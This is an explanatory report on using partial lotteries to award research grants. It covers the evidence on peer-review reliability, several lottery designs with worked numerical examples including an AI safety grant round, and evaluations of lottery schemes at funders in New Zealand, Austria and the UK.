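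Funded grants with poor scores are also unusual. Li and Agha found that the 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50 did better than expected from their scores, probably because NIH staff had hand-picked them. Rejected conference papers avoid some of these difficulties because their authors often publish them elsewhere. Wang found that average review scores identified the better-cited of such papers more successfully than a lottery would.

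### Novel and unfamiliar work

Adding reviewers reduces random errors, which hurt different applicants each round. It does not reduce a bias that all the reviewers share, which hurts the same kind of applicant every time.

There is reasonable evidence of a bias against novelty. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) assigned evaluators to research proposals at random and found that the evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel ones. They also found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, although Wang cites the experiment as showing that they mark down work far from their own field. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), whom Wang also cites, found that when researchers ask the NIH to renew their grants, panels appear to penalise those who change direction. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, cite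 an Australian analysis in which proposals that combined more disciplines were less likely to be funded.

Panels may be right to give novel proposals low scores, since unusual projects may well fail more often. They are wrong only if the novel projects they reject are worth more than the safer ones they fund. Li and Agha's results offer some evidence against this. Good scores predicted papers in the most-cited 0.1% better than they predicted citations overall, which would be surprising if panels missed big successes. But the study covered only projects that panels had approved, so it could not rule out that the most original proposals had all been rejected.

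Cortes and Lawrence argue that some disagreement among reviewers is useful. If reviewers will make errors anyway, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper loses every time. A funder that trained its reviewers to agree could make things worse for an unpopular research agenda, even as measured reliability improved. None of these studies covered AI safety grants, so they don't show whether reviewers there mark down unfamiliar agendas.

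### Weak proposals and close calls

Reviewers are fairly reliable at rejecting weak work and poor at ranking proposals near the funding line, but some of the figures quoted for this are misleading. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) applied a hypothetical funding threshold to real review scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81–82% of the time, but agreed on top-scoring ones only 33–35% of the time. Similarly, at NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee reversed 50.6% of acceptances but only 14.9% of rejections.

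Most of that gap at NeurIPS comes from the low acceptance rate. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would reverse 77.3% of each other's acceptances but only 22.7% of each other's rejections. The real committees' reversal rates were both about 35% lower than these, so by this measure they were no better at rejecting papers than at accepting them.

Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how the two committees would have compared at different acceptance rates, and found that their choices became closer to random as the conference became more selective. At a rate of 34.4%, the committees would have disagreed 35% less often than random committees, the same as at the actual rate. At 16.0% they would have disagreed 25% less often, and at 3.1% only 8% less often, though this last figure is based on about 30 papers per committee. If grants behave the same way, a funder that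 can pay for only one proposal in ten should trust its ranking less than one that can pay for a third of them.

Later citations also suggest that reviewers are better at telling weak papers apart than strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation between scores and citations among 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. But among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to get more citations.

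Reviewers may be better at identifying the very best proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall found that grants at the second percentile or better received significantly more citations than the rest. In Li and Agha's data, grants near percentile 0 each produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near percentile 10. That difference is as large as the total number of such papers an average grant produces. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. This supports letting proposals bypass the lottery, at least for a very small group at the top.

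Some evidence about proposals close to the funding line comes from a period when economic stimulus money let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund more grants. It supported 165 that would otherwise have missed out, alongside 458 that met the usual standard. Wang reports that the two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per million dollars. They may still have differed in quality, but any difference was too small or too noisy to detect. More reviewing is unlikely to settle such cases, since Heyard and colleagues cite an estimate that separating small differences in average scores would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

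In a shorter paper, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers have to score each application against the full range of possible applications, rather than compare only the best ones with each other. A second round of direct comparisons among the finalists might reveal differences that the first scores miss, and a funder could try this before concluding that it can only choose between them at random.

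## How does a partial lottery work, step by step?

A funder running a partial lottery has to decide which proposals enter the draw, whether any bypass it, and whether every entry has the same odds. Most funders that use lotteries follow one of three designs. Three computer scientists have recently proposed two more, which fix particular faults in the existing ones.

### The three common designs

A draw above a threshold has the fewest steps:

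1. Reviewers judge each proposal against a minimum standard.
2. The funder rejects every proposal that falls short.
3. It picks winners at random from the rest until the money runs out.

If n proposals pass and there is money for k of them, each has a k/n chance of being funded. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's Explorer Grants work this way. The drawback is that an outstanding proposal has no better chance than one that barely passed.

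Adding a bypass protects the outstanding proposals:

1. Reviewers score the proposals, and the funder sets an upper and a lower threshold.
2. It funds everything above the upper threshold and rejects everything below the lower one.
3. It draws among the proposals in between for the remaining grants.

If b proposals bypass the draw and m enter it, each entry has a chance of (k − b)/m. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, is one example of a funder that uses a bypass, though its classification varies. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists it among funders that draw above a threshold, while *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists it among those that use a bypass. The two designs overlap, because if the upper threshold is too high for any proposal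 to reach, the funder is drawing from all proposals above the lower one.

A tie-break draw starts from an ordinary ranking:

1. The panel ranks the proposals, and the funder works down the list.
2. Near the funding line, it reaches a group of proposals that the panel cannot separate and the budget cannot cover in full.
3. It draws lots within that group for the remaining grants.

The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main research funder, introduced draws of this kind in its fellowships for junior researchers. The top proposals bypass the draw here too, but the number of entries depends on how many proposals are tied, and if none are, there is no draw. Ties are hard to define because, with only a handful of reviewers, a gap between average scores of 4.9 and 5.0 may not reflect a real difference in quality.

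### The Swiss method

Heyard and colleagues worked out a statistical definition of a tie for the Swiss foundation. It compares proposals by their probable ranks instead of their average scores:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of four parts: the average for the round, the quality of the proposal, the reviewer's tendency to mark high or low, and random error.
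3. From the model, the funder calculates each proposal's expected rank. This is 1 plus, for every rival, the probability that the rival is at least as good.
4. It also calculates an interval that has a 50% probability of containing the proposal's true rank.
5. It sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget would cover.
6. It funds proposals whose whole interval is on the better side of the line, rejects those whose whole interval is on the worse side, and draws among those whose interval crosses it.

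Suppose a proposal has two rivals, one with a 40% chance of being at least as good and the other with a 10% chance. The proposal's expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5.

Heyard and colleagues simulated what the method would have recommended in the foundation's February 2020 call for postdoctoral fellowships. The table covers only proposals that the panels discussed, after referees had picked out the clear winners and losers.

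| Panel | Proposals discussed | Fellowships available | Funded outright | Entered in the draw | Winners of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A draw would have decided only 4 of the 32 fellowships. Three panels needed no draw because the gap at the funding line was wide enough.

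The draws are small partly because the intervals are narrow. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level "a political choice", made because lotteries are controversial and they wanted few proposals to enter. Under the model's assumptions, a 50% interval misses the true rank half the time, so some proposals will be funded or rejected without a draw when their true rank warrants the opposite decision.

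The way a funder constructs its intervals can greatly change how many grants are decided by lottery. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) applied the Swiss rule to a larger round from 2020, with 353 proposals and money for 106. Using the foundation's model, about 99 proposals won outright and 13 entered a draw for the other seven grants. They then built intervals without a model, by replacing all missing reviewer scores with the lowest possible mark, then with the highest, and taking the range of results. Fewer than 9% of the scores were missing, but only about 19 proposals now won outright, and 95 entered a draw for 87 grants.

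Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder has no reason to draw lots if it fully trusts its statistical model and only wants the best expected result. A lottery's expected result is an average over the choices it might produce, so the funder would do at least as well by making the best of those choices directly. The Swiss draw therefore needs another justification. Heyard and colleagues argue that it spares panels long discussions about nearly equal proposals, where bias can affect the decision. A funder might also use a draw because it doubts that its model is right.

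A stranger flaw in the Swiss rule is that a larger budget can hurt an applicant. When Goldberg and colleagues reran the 2020 round with money for 90 grants instead of 89, some proposals' chances fell from 75% to 52%. The extra grant moves the funding line, and more intervals may cross the new line.

### Never funding a clearly worse proposal

A lottery among all proposals above a threshold can fund a mediocre proposal and reject an excellent one, even when every reviewer preferred the excellent one. Goldberg and colleagues' 2025 method rules this out. It needs only a range of plausible quality for each proposal, such as its lowest and highest reviewer scores. Proposal A is clearly better than proposal B if the bottom of A's range is above the top of B's. If the ranges overlap, the funder treats their order as unknown.

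The condition is that whenever A is clearly better than B and B wins a grant, A must win one too. An ordinary ranking by score would also meet this condition, so it does not explain why anyone should draw lots. The reason comes from a second requirement, which concerns the worst case. The funder considers every ranking that is consistent with the ranges, any of which might be the true one. It then sets the proposals' chances, p₁ to pₙ, which must add up to the number of grants k. It chooses them to make this quantity as large as possible:

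the minimum, over all consistent rankings, of the sum of pᵢ for the top k proposals in that ranking.

This sum is the expected number of the true best k proposals that the funder will support. By maximising the sum's minimum, the funder guarantees itself the highest expected number it can without knowing the true ranking.

Suppose four proposals compete for two grants. A's scores range from 7 to 9, B's from 3 to 8, C's from 4 to 6 and D's from 4 to 5. A is clearly better than C and D, but the ranges of every other pair overlap. A must therefore be among the best two, and any of the other three could join it. The table compares four ways to choose, using the midpoint of each range where a rule needs a single score.

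| Rule | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | D's chance | Expected number of the true best two funded, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the two highest midpoints | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Draw among all four | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Swiss rule | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 2025 method | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |

The draw among all four violates the condition half the time, because whenever A loses, at least one of C and D wins. The Swiss rule satisfies the condition here, but gives D no chance even though D might be the second-best proposal. The 2025 method covers all three possibilities equally.

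With many proposals, the chances that give the best guarantee may still break the condition, so the funder makes a final adjustment, which never weakens the guarantee. For every pair in which one proposal is clearly better, the funder moves chance from the worse proposal to the better one until the better one is certain to win or the worse one has no chance left.

Under this method, a larger budget can still lower a proposal's chance of being funded. If the example had only one grant, A and B would each have a 50% chance, because only they could be the best proposal. With two grants, B's chance falls to 33%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always give the best worst-case guarantee and also ensure that a larger budget never lowers any proposal's chance.

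The 2025 method's extra mathematics makes more difference when score ranges are wide. In the 353-proposal Swiss round, with the foundation's own intervals, the method would have funded about 100 proposals outright and drawn among 12 for six grants, almost the same as the Swiss rule. In one simulation with NeurIPS papers, by contrast, the Swiss rule gave every entry a 20% chance, while the 2025 method gave entries chances from 16% to 83%. A funder whose reviewers mostly agree could use the simpler Swiss rule and lose little.

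### Limiting the effect of one score

Under all these designs, a small change in one score can move a proposal across a boundary and sharply change its chances. In their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues give an example with eight proposals and two grants. One proposal wins outright, and two others each have a 50% chance of the second grant. Then one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by a single point, which puts it in the draw. Its chance rises from zero to 33%, and the other two fall from 50% to 33%, even though no reviewer has changed their mind about them.

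An ordinary ranking is even more abrupt, since one point at the funding line can turn certain rejection into certain funding. But funders adopt lotteries partly to make tiny score differences matter less, so the jumps are awkward. Goldberg and colleagues simulated draws using real review scores from NeurIPS and ICLR, and looked for the most disruptive change to a single review. They found that a one-point change on a ten-point scale could alter a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under both the Swiss rule and the 2025 method.

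Their remedy is a "smooth" lottery, which meets this condition for any change in the scores:

total change in all proposals' chances ≤ L × total change in all scores.

The funder sets the limit L, and both totals ignore whether a change is up or down. To meet the condition, Goldberg and colleagues propose a procedure in which a proposal's chance rises in a straight line with its score:

1. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them for each proposal.
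2. Multiply each average by a slope, w. If each proposal has r reviews, w is L × r / 2.
3. Add the same number, b, to every result.
4. Count any result below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. These are the proposals' chances.
5. Choose b so that the chances add up to the number of grants.

In the invented example below, four proposals with three reviews each compete for two grants, and the slope is 2. At first b is −0.6. Then one reviewer raises their score for proposal G by 0.15, which raises its average by 0.05. To keep the total at two grants, b has to fall to −0.65.

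| Proposal | Average score before | Chance before | Average score after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| F | 0.70 | 80% | 0.70 | 75% |
| G | 0.40 | 20% | 0.45 | 25% |
| H | 0.20 | 0% | 0.20 | 0% |

G gains five percentage points and F loses five, for a total change of 10 points. With a slope of 2 and three reviews, L is 4/3, so the condition would have allowed a total change of up to 20 points.

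The slope controls how much the lottery resembles a ranking. If it is steep, few proposals have a chance between 0 and 100%, and the result is close to funding the top of the list. A flat slope gives nearly all proposals similar odds, which lowers the quality of the selection. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally smooth rule could lose much less quality in the worst case. The procedure also fixes the budget problem, because an extra grant never lowers any proposal's chance.

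The smooth lottery and the 2025 method can conflict. If the proposals' ranges were all very narrow and none overlapped, the 2025 condition would force the funder to follow the ranking exactly. A tiny change at the funding line would then make a proposal that was certain to be funded certain to be rejected, and another would take its place. A funder can satisfy both conditions only if it treats small differences as overlaps and calls a proposal "clearly better" only when the difference is large. The smooth lottery suits a small panel, where one reviewer has a lot of influence, but it assumes that reviewers all mean roughly the same thing by a point. The 2025 method uses only the order of the ranges, so it is safer when the numbers are hard to trust.

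### A worked example from AI safety

A 2026 grant round for AI safety projects shows how these designs would change applicants' odds. The organiser, a new initiative called grantmaking.ai that is hosted by Manifund, had $1 million to give away in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund names three reviewers. According to its funder bulletin, the round drew 581 applications. Of these, 143 were screened out, and a reviewer endorsed 91. The round funded 33 projects, with an average grant of $30,303.

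The table shows what each applicant's chance of a grant would have been if the round had used a lottery to award the same number of grants. The round did not use one, and the number of tied applications in the last row is invented.

| Design | Funded outright | Entered in the draw | Grants left to draw | Chance for each entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among all applications not screened out | 0 | 438 | 33 | 7.5% |
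| Draw among the endorsed applications | 0 | 91 | 33 | 36% |
| Bypass for ten endorsed applications | 10 | 81 | 23 | 28% |
| Tie-break draw, with ten tied for the last five grants | 28 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The bypass guarantees ten applicants a grant and lowers the chance of a grant for each of the other 81 by about eight percentage points. That may be worthwhile if reviewers can identify the best ten, and there is better evidence that they can pick out a very small top group than that they can rank the rest.

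The choice of screen has a larger effect than the bypass. A draw among the 91 would have left 490 applicants, or 84%, with no chance, so most of the selection would still have depended on three people's opinions. A draw among all 438 would have reduced their influence, but on average only about seven of the 33 grants would have gone to projects that a reviewer had endorsed.

These figures also assume that the reviewers would have been happy to fund any of the 91. But an endorsement might have meant only that a project deserved a closer look. Reviewers who knew that chance would make the final choice might well have endorsed fewer projects, which would have raised each project's odds of being funded.

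The more elaborate methods would have required extra work because they all need several reviewers to score the same proposals. If all three reviewers had scored each of the 91 proposals, they would have made 273 assessments. A draw among endorsed applications would have needed no scores.

### Practical choices

#### Unequal grant sizes

The chances above assume that the budget always covers 33 grants. If every winner had needed $50,000, $1 million would have paid for only 20 grants, and an endorsed applicant's chance would have been 22% instead of 36%.

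The simplest method is to put the proposals in random order and fund each in full until the remaining money can't cover the next one. If $12,000 remains and the next project needs $40,000, the funder can offer the $12,000 as partial funding, find more money, or skip to the next project it can afford. Skipping improves the odds for small requests, so the funder should announce the rule before the draw.

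Equal odds also reward large requests. With a 36% chance of funding, a $50,000 request is worth $18,000 to the applicant on average, while a $5,000 request is worth only $1,800. So reviewers need to check budgets during the screen, because nobody will weigh a project's cost against its merit after that.

The 2025 method assumes grants of equal size. Goldberg and colleagues suggest it could be extended by dividing each request into equal units and entering each unit separately. A $50,000 request could become ten units of $5,000, of which perhaps six would win. They acknowledge that applicants might then misstate their costs, and some projects would be useless with 60% of the money.

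#### Repeat entries

Each extra entry in a draw raises the applicant's chances, even if it repeats an idea that a panel could recognize as a duplicate. The grantmaking.ai round let people submit several applications. In a draw for 33 grants among 91 entries, someone with two entries would have had a 60% chance of winning at least once, and someone with three a 75% chance. Limiting each person or team to one entry in the draw would prevent this, while still letting them submit several ideas for the reviewers to choose from.

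Proposals that pass the screen but lose the draw could enter later rounds without another review. This would save everyone time, but the losing proposals would accumulate. If 58 proposals carried over from the first round and another 91 passed the screen in the second, 149 would compete for 33 grants, and each proposal's chance would fall to 22%. Limiting how many rounds a proposal may stay in the draw would keep the pool from growing too large.

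#### Publishing the draw

Applicants have to trust that the draw was fair. The Swiss foundation draws slips of paper from a glass jar in public. This is easy to follow when every entry has the same chance, but the newer methods give entries different chances.

Goldberg and colleagues recommend systematic sampling, which needs only one random number. The funder lays the proposals end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its chance of being funded. In the earlier example of the 2025 method, A would occupy the stretch from 0 to 1, B from 1 to 1.33, C from 1.33 to 1.67 and D from 1.67 to 2. The funder then picks a random number between 0 and 1, and funds the proposals at that point and at every step of 1 after it. If the number is 0.45, the points are 0.45 and 1.45, so A and C are funded.

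Anyone can check the result if the funder publishes the order of the applications and their chances beforehand. The funder should also take the random number from a source it doesn't control, since it could otherwise try several numbers and keep the one it liked. It can list application codes instead of names, so that unsuccessful applicants stay anonymous.

#### Telling winners whether they were drawn

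The Swiss foundation warns applicants in advance that it may use a draw. Heyard and colleagues reported that the foundation had received no reaction from applicants, positive or negative. Whether to tell individual winners how they won is a separate decision. There is nothing to hide if every winner is drawn, but if some proposals bypass the draw, telling winners reveals which of them the panel chose and which were lucky. Future employers and funders might well value the lucky winners' grants less.

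Rejected applicants gain more than funded ones from knowing whether the draw decided their result. Someone who passed the screen but lost the draw can reasonably submit the same proposal elsewhere, while someone who failed the screen should probably revise it first.

Whatever it tells applicants, the funder should keep a record of who entered the draw and each entrant's chance of winning. Comparing winners and losers of the same draw is one of the few clean ways to measure what a grant achieves. Publishing the full record would reveal which winners bypassed the draw, so a funder that wants to keep that private can't publish all of it.

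## What happened when science funders drew lots?

Science funders have been drawing lots for grants for more than a decade. Most applicants accept the method for small, speculative grants, and one British scheme has attracted far more applicants since it began. But nobody has shown that a lottery leads to more original research than a panel's choices, because funders changed other rules at the same time or had nothing to compare the lottery with.

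The method is still spreading. An August 2026 feature in Nature, *When the best decision is no decision*, describes "a new wave of funders" that use lotteries to break ties. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) names several British funders that use the method, including the Natural Environment Research Council and the health research charity Wellcome.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

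The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants since 2013, so winners can be compared with losers who differed from them only by luck. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) compared 88 researchers who had passed the screen, following them for an average of 3.8 years. They calculated rate ratios, which are the winners' rate of publications or citations divided by the losers' rate.

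| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The best estimate is that winners published 5% less than losers and received 6% more citations. But the intervals are wide. Winning could have reduced publications by as much as a third or raised them by as much as 39%, so we can't tell from this study whether the grants were useless or fairly productive.

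Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of the money, not of drawing lots, because everyone in the comparison had entered a draw. Explorer Grants have never used a ranking panel, so there are no panel-selected recipients to compare with the lottery winners. If winners and losers really did perform equally, these grants would have made little difference to output, whoever chose the recipients.

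Such a small effect could have several causes. The grants are worth NZ$150,000 (about £70,000) over three years, according to the presentation *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*. That is probably a small part of what an established team spends, and some losers may have found money elsewhere. The average follow-up was also less than a year longer than the grants. The council was looking for ideas that could transform a field, and a count of papers after four years would probably not detect one.

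### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched 1000 Ideas in 2019 for basic research too speculative for its ordinary grants. In five calls between 2020 and 2025, it received 1,135 applications and made 107 awards averaging about €150,000.

Two members of the FWF's board score each application without seeing the applicant's name. An international jury assesses the best applications, chooses some to fund outright and marks others as worthy of funding. The board then draws a similar number of winners from the second group, using sealed letters. It doesn't tell grant recipients whether they were chosen by the jury or by the draw.

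The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the scheme for the FWF. Its report, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the lottery made past citations matter less and novelty matter more. It also found that the funded researchers' later results varied more than those of researchers with ordinary FWF grants. The second finding is more credible than the first, but neither is much evidence about the lottery.

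#### Past citations and novelty

Vingre and colleagues measured what applicants had published before they applied, then estimated how each measure related to winning funding. The table shows the change in an applicant's chance of funding, in percentage points, for each standard deviation above average on that measure.

| Trait of earlier publications | Applications outside the draw | Applications in the draw |
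|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for field | −0.2 | −15.8 |
| Mixing of disciplines | −2.0 | +10.5 |
| Disruption (later papers cite the work instead of what it built on) | −0.4 | +52.6 |

In a fair draw, an applicant's record can't affect the chance of winning, so every figure in the last column should be close to zero. A lottery can remove a panel's preference for highly cited people, but it has no way to favour novel ones, so it is hard to believe that drawing sealed letters gave disruptive researchers an advantage of 53 percentage points.

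The most likely explanation is luck, since few applications reached the draw. Vingre and colleagues call the results "indicative". The way they prepared the data may also have contributed. For anyone who ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, they kept only the first winning application. This removes the earlier losses of people who won later, which changes the group of losers that winners are compared with.

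The column for applications outside the draw doesn't support the claim about citations either. It shows almost no link between past citations and success, so the lottery had no preference for well-cited applicants to remove. This might be because review was anonymous and the jury couldn't look up anyone's record. The column does show a small disadvantage for people who mix disciplines. A draw would have kept that bias out of the last step of selection, a modest benefit.

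#### More varied results

Vingre and colleagues measured how much results varied by calculating the standard deviation in citations that remained after accounting for average trends and lasting differences between researchers.

| | 1000 Ideas | Ordinary FWF grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 3.01 | 2.45 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.97 | 2.52 |

Vingre and colleagues attribute the extra variation to the funding because the difference between the two schemes is statistically significant among funded applicants but not among unfunded ones. Yet the difference among unfunded applicants is about four-fifths as large, so much of the extra variation probably comes from who applies to a scheme for risky ideas. The evaluation also combines the jury's choices with the winners of the draw, so it can't show whether either group had more varied results.

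Winning a grant seemed to lead researchers to mix disciplines slightly more. Their later papers scored 0.027 higher than those of unsuccessful applicants on an index of disciplinary mix that averages 0.54. Their average citations did not clearly change. Both findings again concern the effect of the grant, however the researcher won it.

#### Projects that failed

Because 1000 Ideas tells applicants that it accepts failure, the evaluation asked awardees whether a major approach or hypothesis had failed. Twelve said yes, 19 said no and 25 said their project was still running. The evaluation reports a failure rate of 21% (12 of 56), which Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, an article about the findings, gives as "around one-quarter". Without the unfinished projects, the rate is 39% (12 of 31).

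Hypotheses also fail under ordinary grants, but no comparable figure exists for those, so it is unclear whether 39% is high. Many of the failures were useful. Several researchers said they had found a better method or a different question after their original plan failed.

The draw doesn't seem to have favoured riskier ideas than the jury did. Among survey respondents whose projects the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failure. The figure was 46% among those who entered the draw and 40% among those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Still, anonymous applications and a jury told to look for risky ideas may be enough to explain the kind of work that 1000 Ideas supports.

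According to the evaluation, the scheme also attracted further money. A reporting database lists €47.5 million in later grants, about three times what the FWF spent. In the survey, 12 awardees reported a total of €6.2 million. The database may include large collaborations that had little to do with the original project, and neither figure shows how much unsuccessful applicants later raised.

The FWF responded that it would keep 1000 Ideas as a separate scheme if its budget allowed. It plans to use the draw flexibly, depending on the competition and the quality of applications, and to set the criteria for using it in advance.

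### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has the best evidence on who applies to a lottery. In 2022 it began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to about £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and the Academy picks the winners from these at random. The figures below come from the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

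| | Before the lottery | Under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | about 600 | over 1,100 in the latest round |
| Asian or Asian British researchers' share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British researchers' share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers' share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British researchers' share of awards | 2% | 3% |
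| Share of awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or to independent researchers | 85% | 87% |

Before the lottery, Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications, and it still is. They win more grants than before, mainly because more of them apply. The gap could come from the screen, which the lottery didn't replace, or from luck in the draws.

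An increase in applications might have other causes, such as a general rise in demand for grants. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) therefore compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes, because an equal rise in all three would make the lottery an unlikely cause. It found that the lottery scheme gained about 500 extra applicants a year.

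Their abstract contradicts itself by saying that applicant numbers rose in every ethnic group but that the number of white applicants "declined disproportionately". The second statement presumably means that white applicants' share fell. A rough calculation from the Academy's figures shows how a group's share can fall while its numbers rise. If Asian researchers made up 13% of 600 applications and later 19% of 1,100, their applications rose from 78 to 209. Everyone else's rose from 522 to 891, but fell from 87% to 81% of the total.

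Fellowships are a useful but imperfect comparison, because a fellowship can support someone for years and its applicants may respond to different pressures from people who want £10,000 for a small project. Thomas and colleagues also studied the applicants rather than their proposals. They suggest that a wider pool could bring more diverse ideas, but a sociologist from an under-represented group may want to study the same questions as everyone else.

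### The Volkswagen Foundation and the University of Leeds

The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! scheme would be better suited to comparing a lottery with a panel. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, the foundation introduced the draw in 2017. A panel filters out weaker proposals and chooses the strongest for half of the money. The other winners are drawn from the proposals that remain. In its guidance, the foundation planned to award 15 to 20 grants by each route, with its legal officer supervising the draw.

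Both groups of winners apply under the same call and rules, which removes many of the problems with the Austrian comparison. However, the panel chooses first, so the draw never includes its favourites. If the panel's projects did better, this would show that the panel could recognise some good proposals, but not how well it could rank the others. With fewer than 20 projects in each group per round, it would also take years to detect anything but a large difference.

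The University of Leeds ran a much smaller lottery in 2023, for projects to improve its own research culture. Davies and Ingram, who work at the university, report that reviewers rejected 14 of the 26 new proposals and funded the six that met all six criteria. Another six met five criteria and entered a draw. The first one drawn was expensive and used up the remaining money, so the lottery decided only one grant.

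One of the safeguards could have made the draw unfair. The organisers planned to rerun the draw if the result appeared to favour a privileged group. This would have let them reject a valid result because they disliked it, and given applicants unequal chances. In the end, they didn't need to rerun it. A funder that wants a certain mix of winners can announce the rules beforehand, divide the applications into groups and draw from each.

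The Leeds organisers hoped the lottery would save reviewers' time, but four of the seven reviewers who answered a questionnaire said they had spent as long as usual, and the others weren't sure. Several disliked having to answer yes or no to each criterion. One realised that each extra proposal in the draw reduced the others' chances, while another hoped the draw would give doubtful proposals a chance. Adding a lottery can therefore change how reviewers screen proposals, even if the criteria stay the same.

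The round was easier to administer than the previous one. It needed 14 reviewers instead of 20, and all of them finished their reviews. The year before, three reviewers had left 15 reviews incomplete. But Leeds had also simplified the criteria and put reviewers in pairs, and these changes may explain the improvement better than the draw, which involved only six proposals.

### Whether applicants find it fair

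Most applicants in the larger surveys accepted a lottery for the scheme they applied to, and winners were more likely to accept it than losers. In Liu and colleagues' survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 63% found random selection acceptable and 25% did not. For 1000 Ideas, 81% of awardees and 57% of unsuccessful applicants who gave an opinion found it acceptable. Only 29% of the unsuccessful applicants replied to the survey, so it is hard to know what the others thought.

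Anonymous review was more popular, supported by 97% of the Austrian awardees and 85% of the unsuccessful applicants. About half of unsuccessful applicants, and nearly half of awardees, associated a lottery with a greater risk of funding poor projects. Vingre and colleagues report that an evaluation of Experiment! found similar worries about quality and prestige, but also a belief that the draw reduced bias.

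Awardees of the 1000 Ideas scheme were also more willing to accept a lottery for its small, speculative grants than for other kinds. Of those who answered, 42 out of 52 accepted it for the scheme and 31 out of 48 accepted it for other grants. Some New Zealand applicants wanted the council to fund outstanding applications outright, so that only equally good ones would enter the draw. Explorer Grants don't have such a bypass.

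Opinions at Leeds were harsher. Of 12 applicants who responded, four were not at all convinced by the reasons for the lottery, and two of those four had won funding. One successful applicant said that losing would have made them "very negative" about the lottery. A reviewer worried that a lottery would hurt early-career researchers, because reviewers sometimes give them the benefit of the doubt. Applicants also complained that the rejection letters didn't make clear whether a proposal had failed the screen or lost the draw.

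The head of the British Academy gave a more favourable account in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), saying that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result. This is plausible, since losing a draw is no judgement on someone's work, but the claim comes from a funder defending its own scheme. Colleagues of Davies and Ingram also pointed out that losing a draw is frustrating because it leaves applicants with nothing to improve before trying again.

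Many applicants seem to reach the same conclusion. Of the applicants to 1000 Ideas who lost the draw and applied again, 17% resubmitted the same proposal unchanged, 24% made only superficial changes, and 21% switched to a different idea.

### The cost of more applications

A lottery doesn't always attract more applicants. Leeds received 35 applications the year before it introduced a draw and 32 the year it did. Applications to 1000 Ideas, which has used a draw from the start, fell from 306 in 2020 to 158 in 2022, then rose to 222 in 2025. Only 10 of the 62 awardees who answered said the draw had influenced their decision to apply. At Leeds, three of 12 applicants said it had influenced them, all negatively. These surveys leave out anyone the lottery deterred from applying.

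Applications to the British Academy rose much more, and they kept rising after the first year. Davies and Ingram cite an early report of a 32% increase, and the latest round was more than 80% above the old level. The Academy presents this as a success, and it may well be one for people who had never thought it worth applying. But unless the budget grows too, more applications mean more work for the same number of grants.

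Suppose a funder makes 150 grants and each application takes four days to write. Both numbers are hypothetical, but the application totals come from the Academy.

| | 600 applications | 1,100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grant | 25% | 14% |
| Total time spent writing | 2,400 days | 4,400 days |
| Time spent writing per grant | 16 days | 29 days |

Twenty-nine days is a lot of work for a £10,000 grant, and applicants don't seem to compensate by writing faster. In New Zealand, 75% said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application. Reviewers would have to spend 45% less time on each application to keep their total workload the same, but at Leeds they saved no time.

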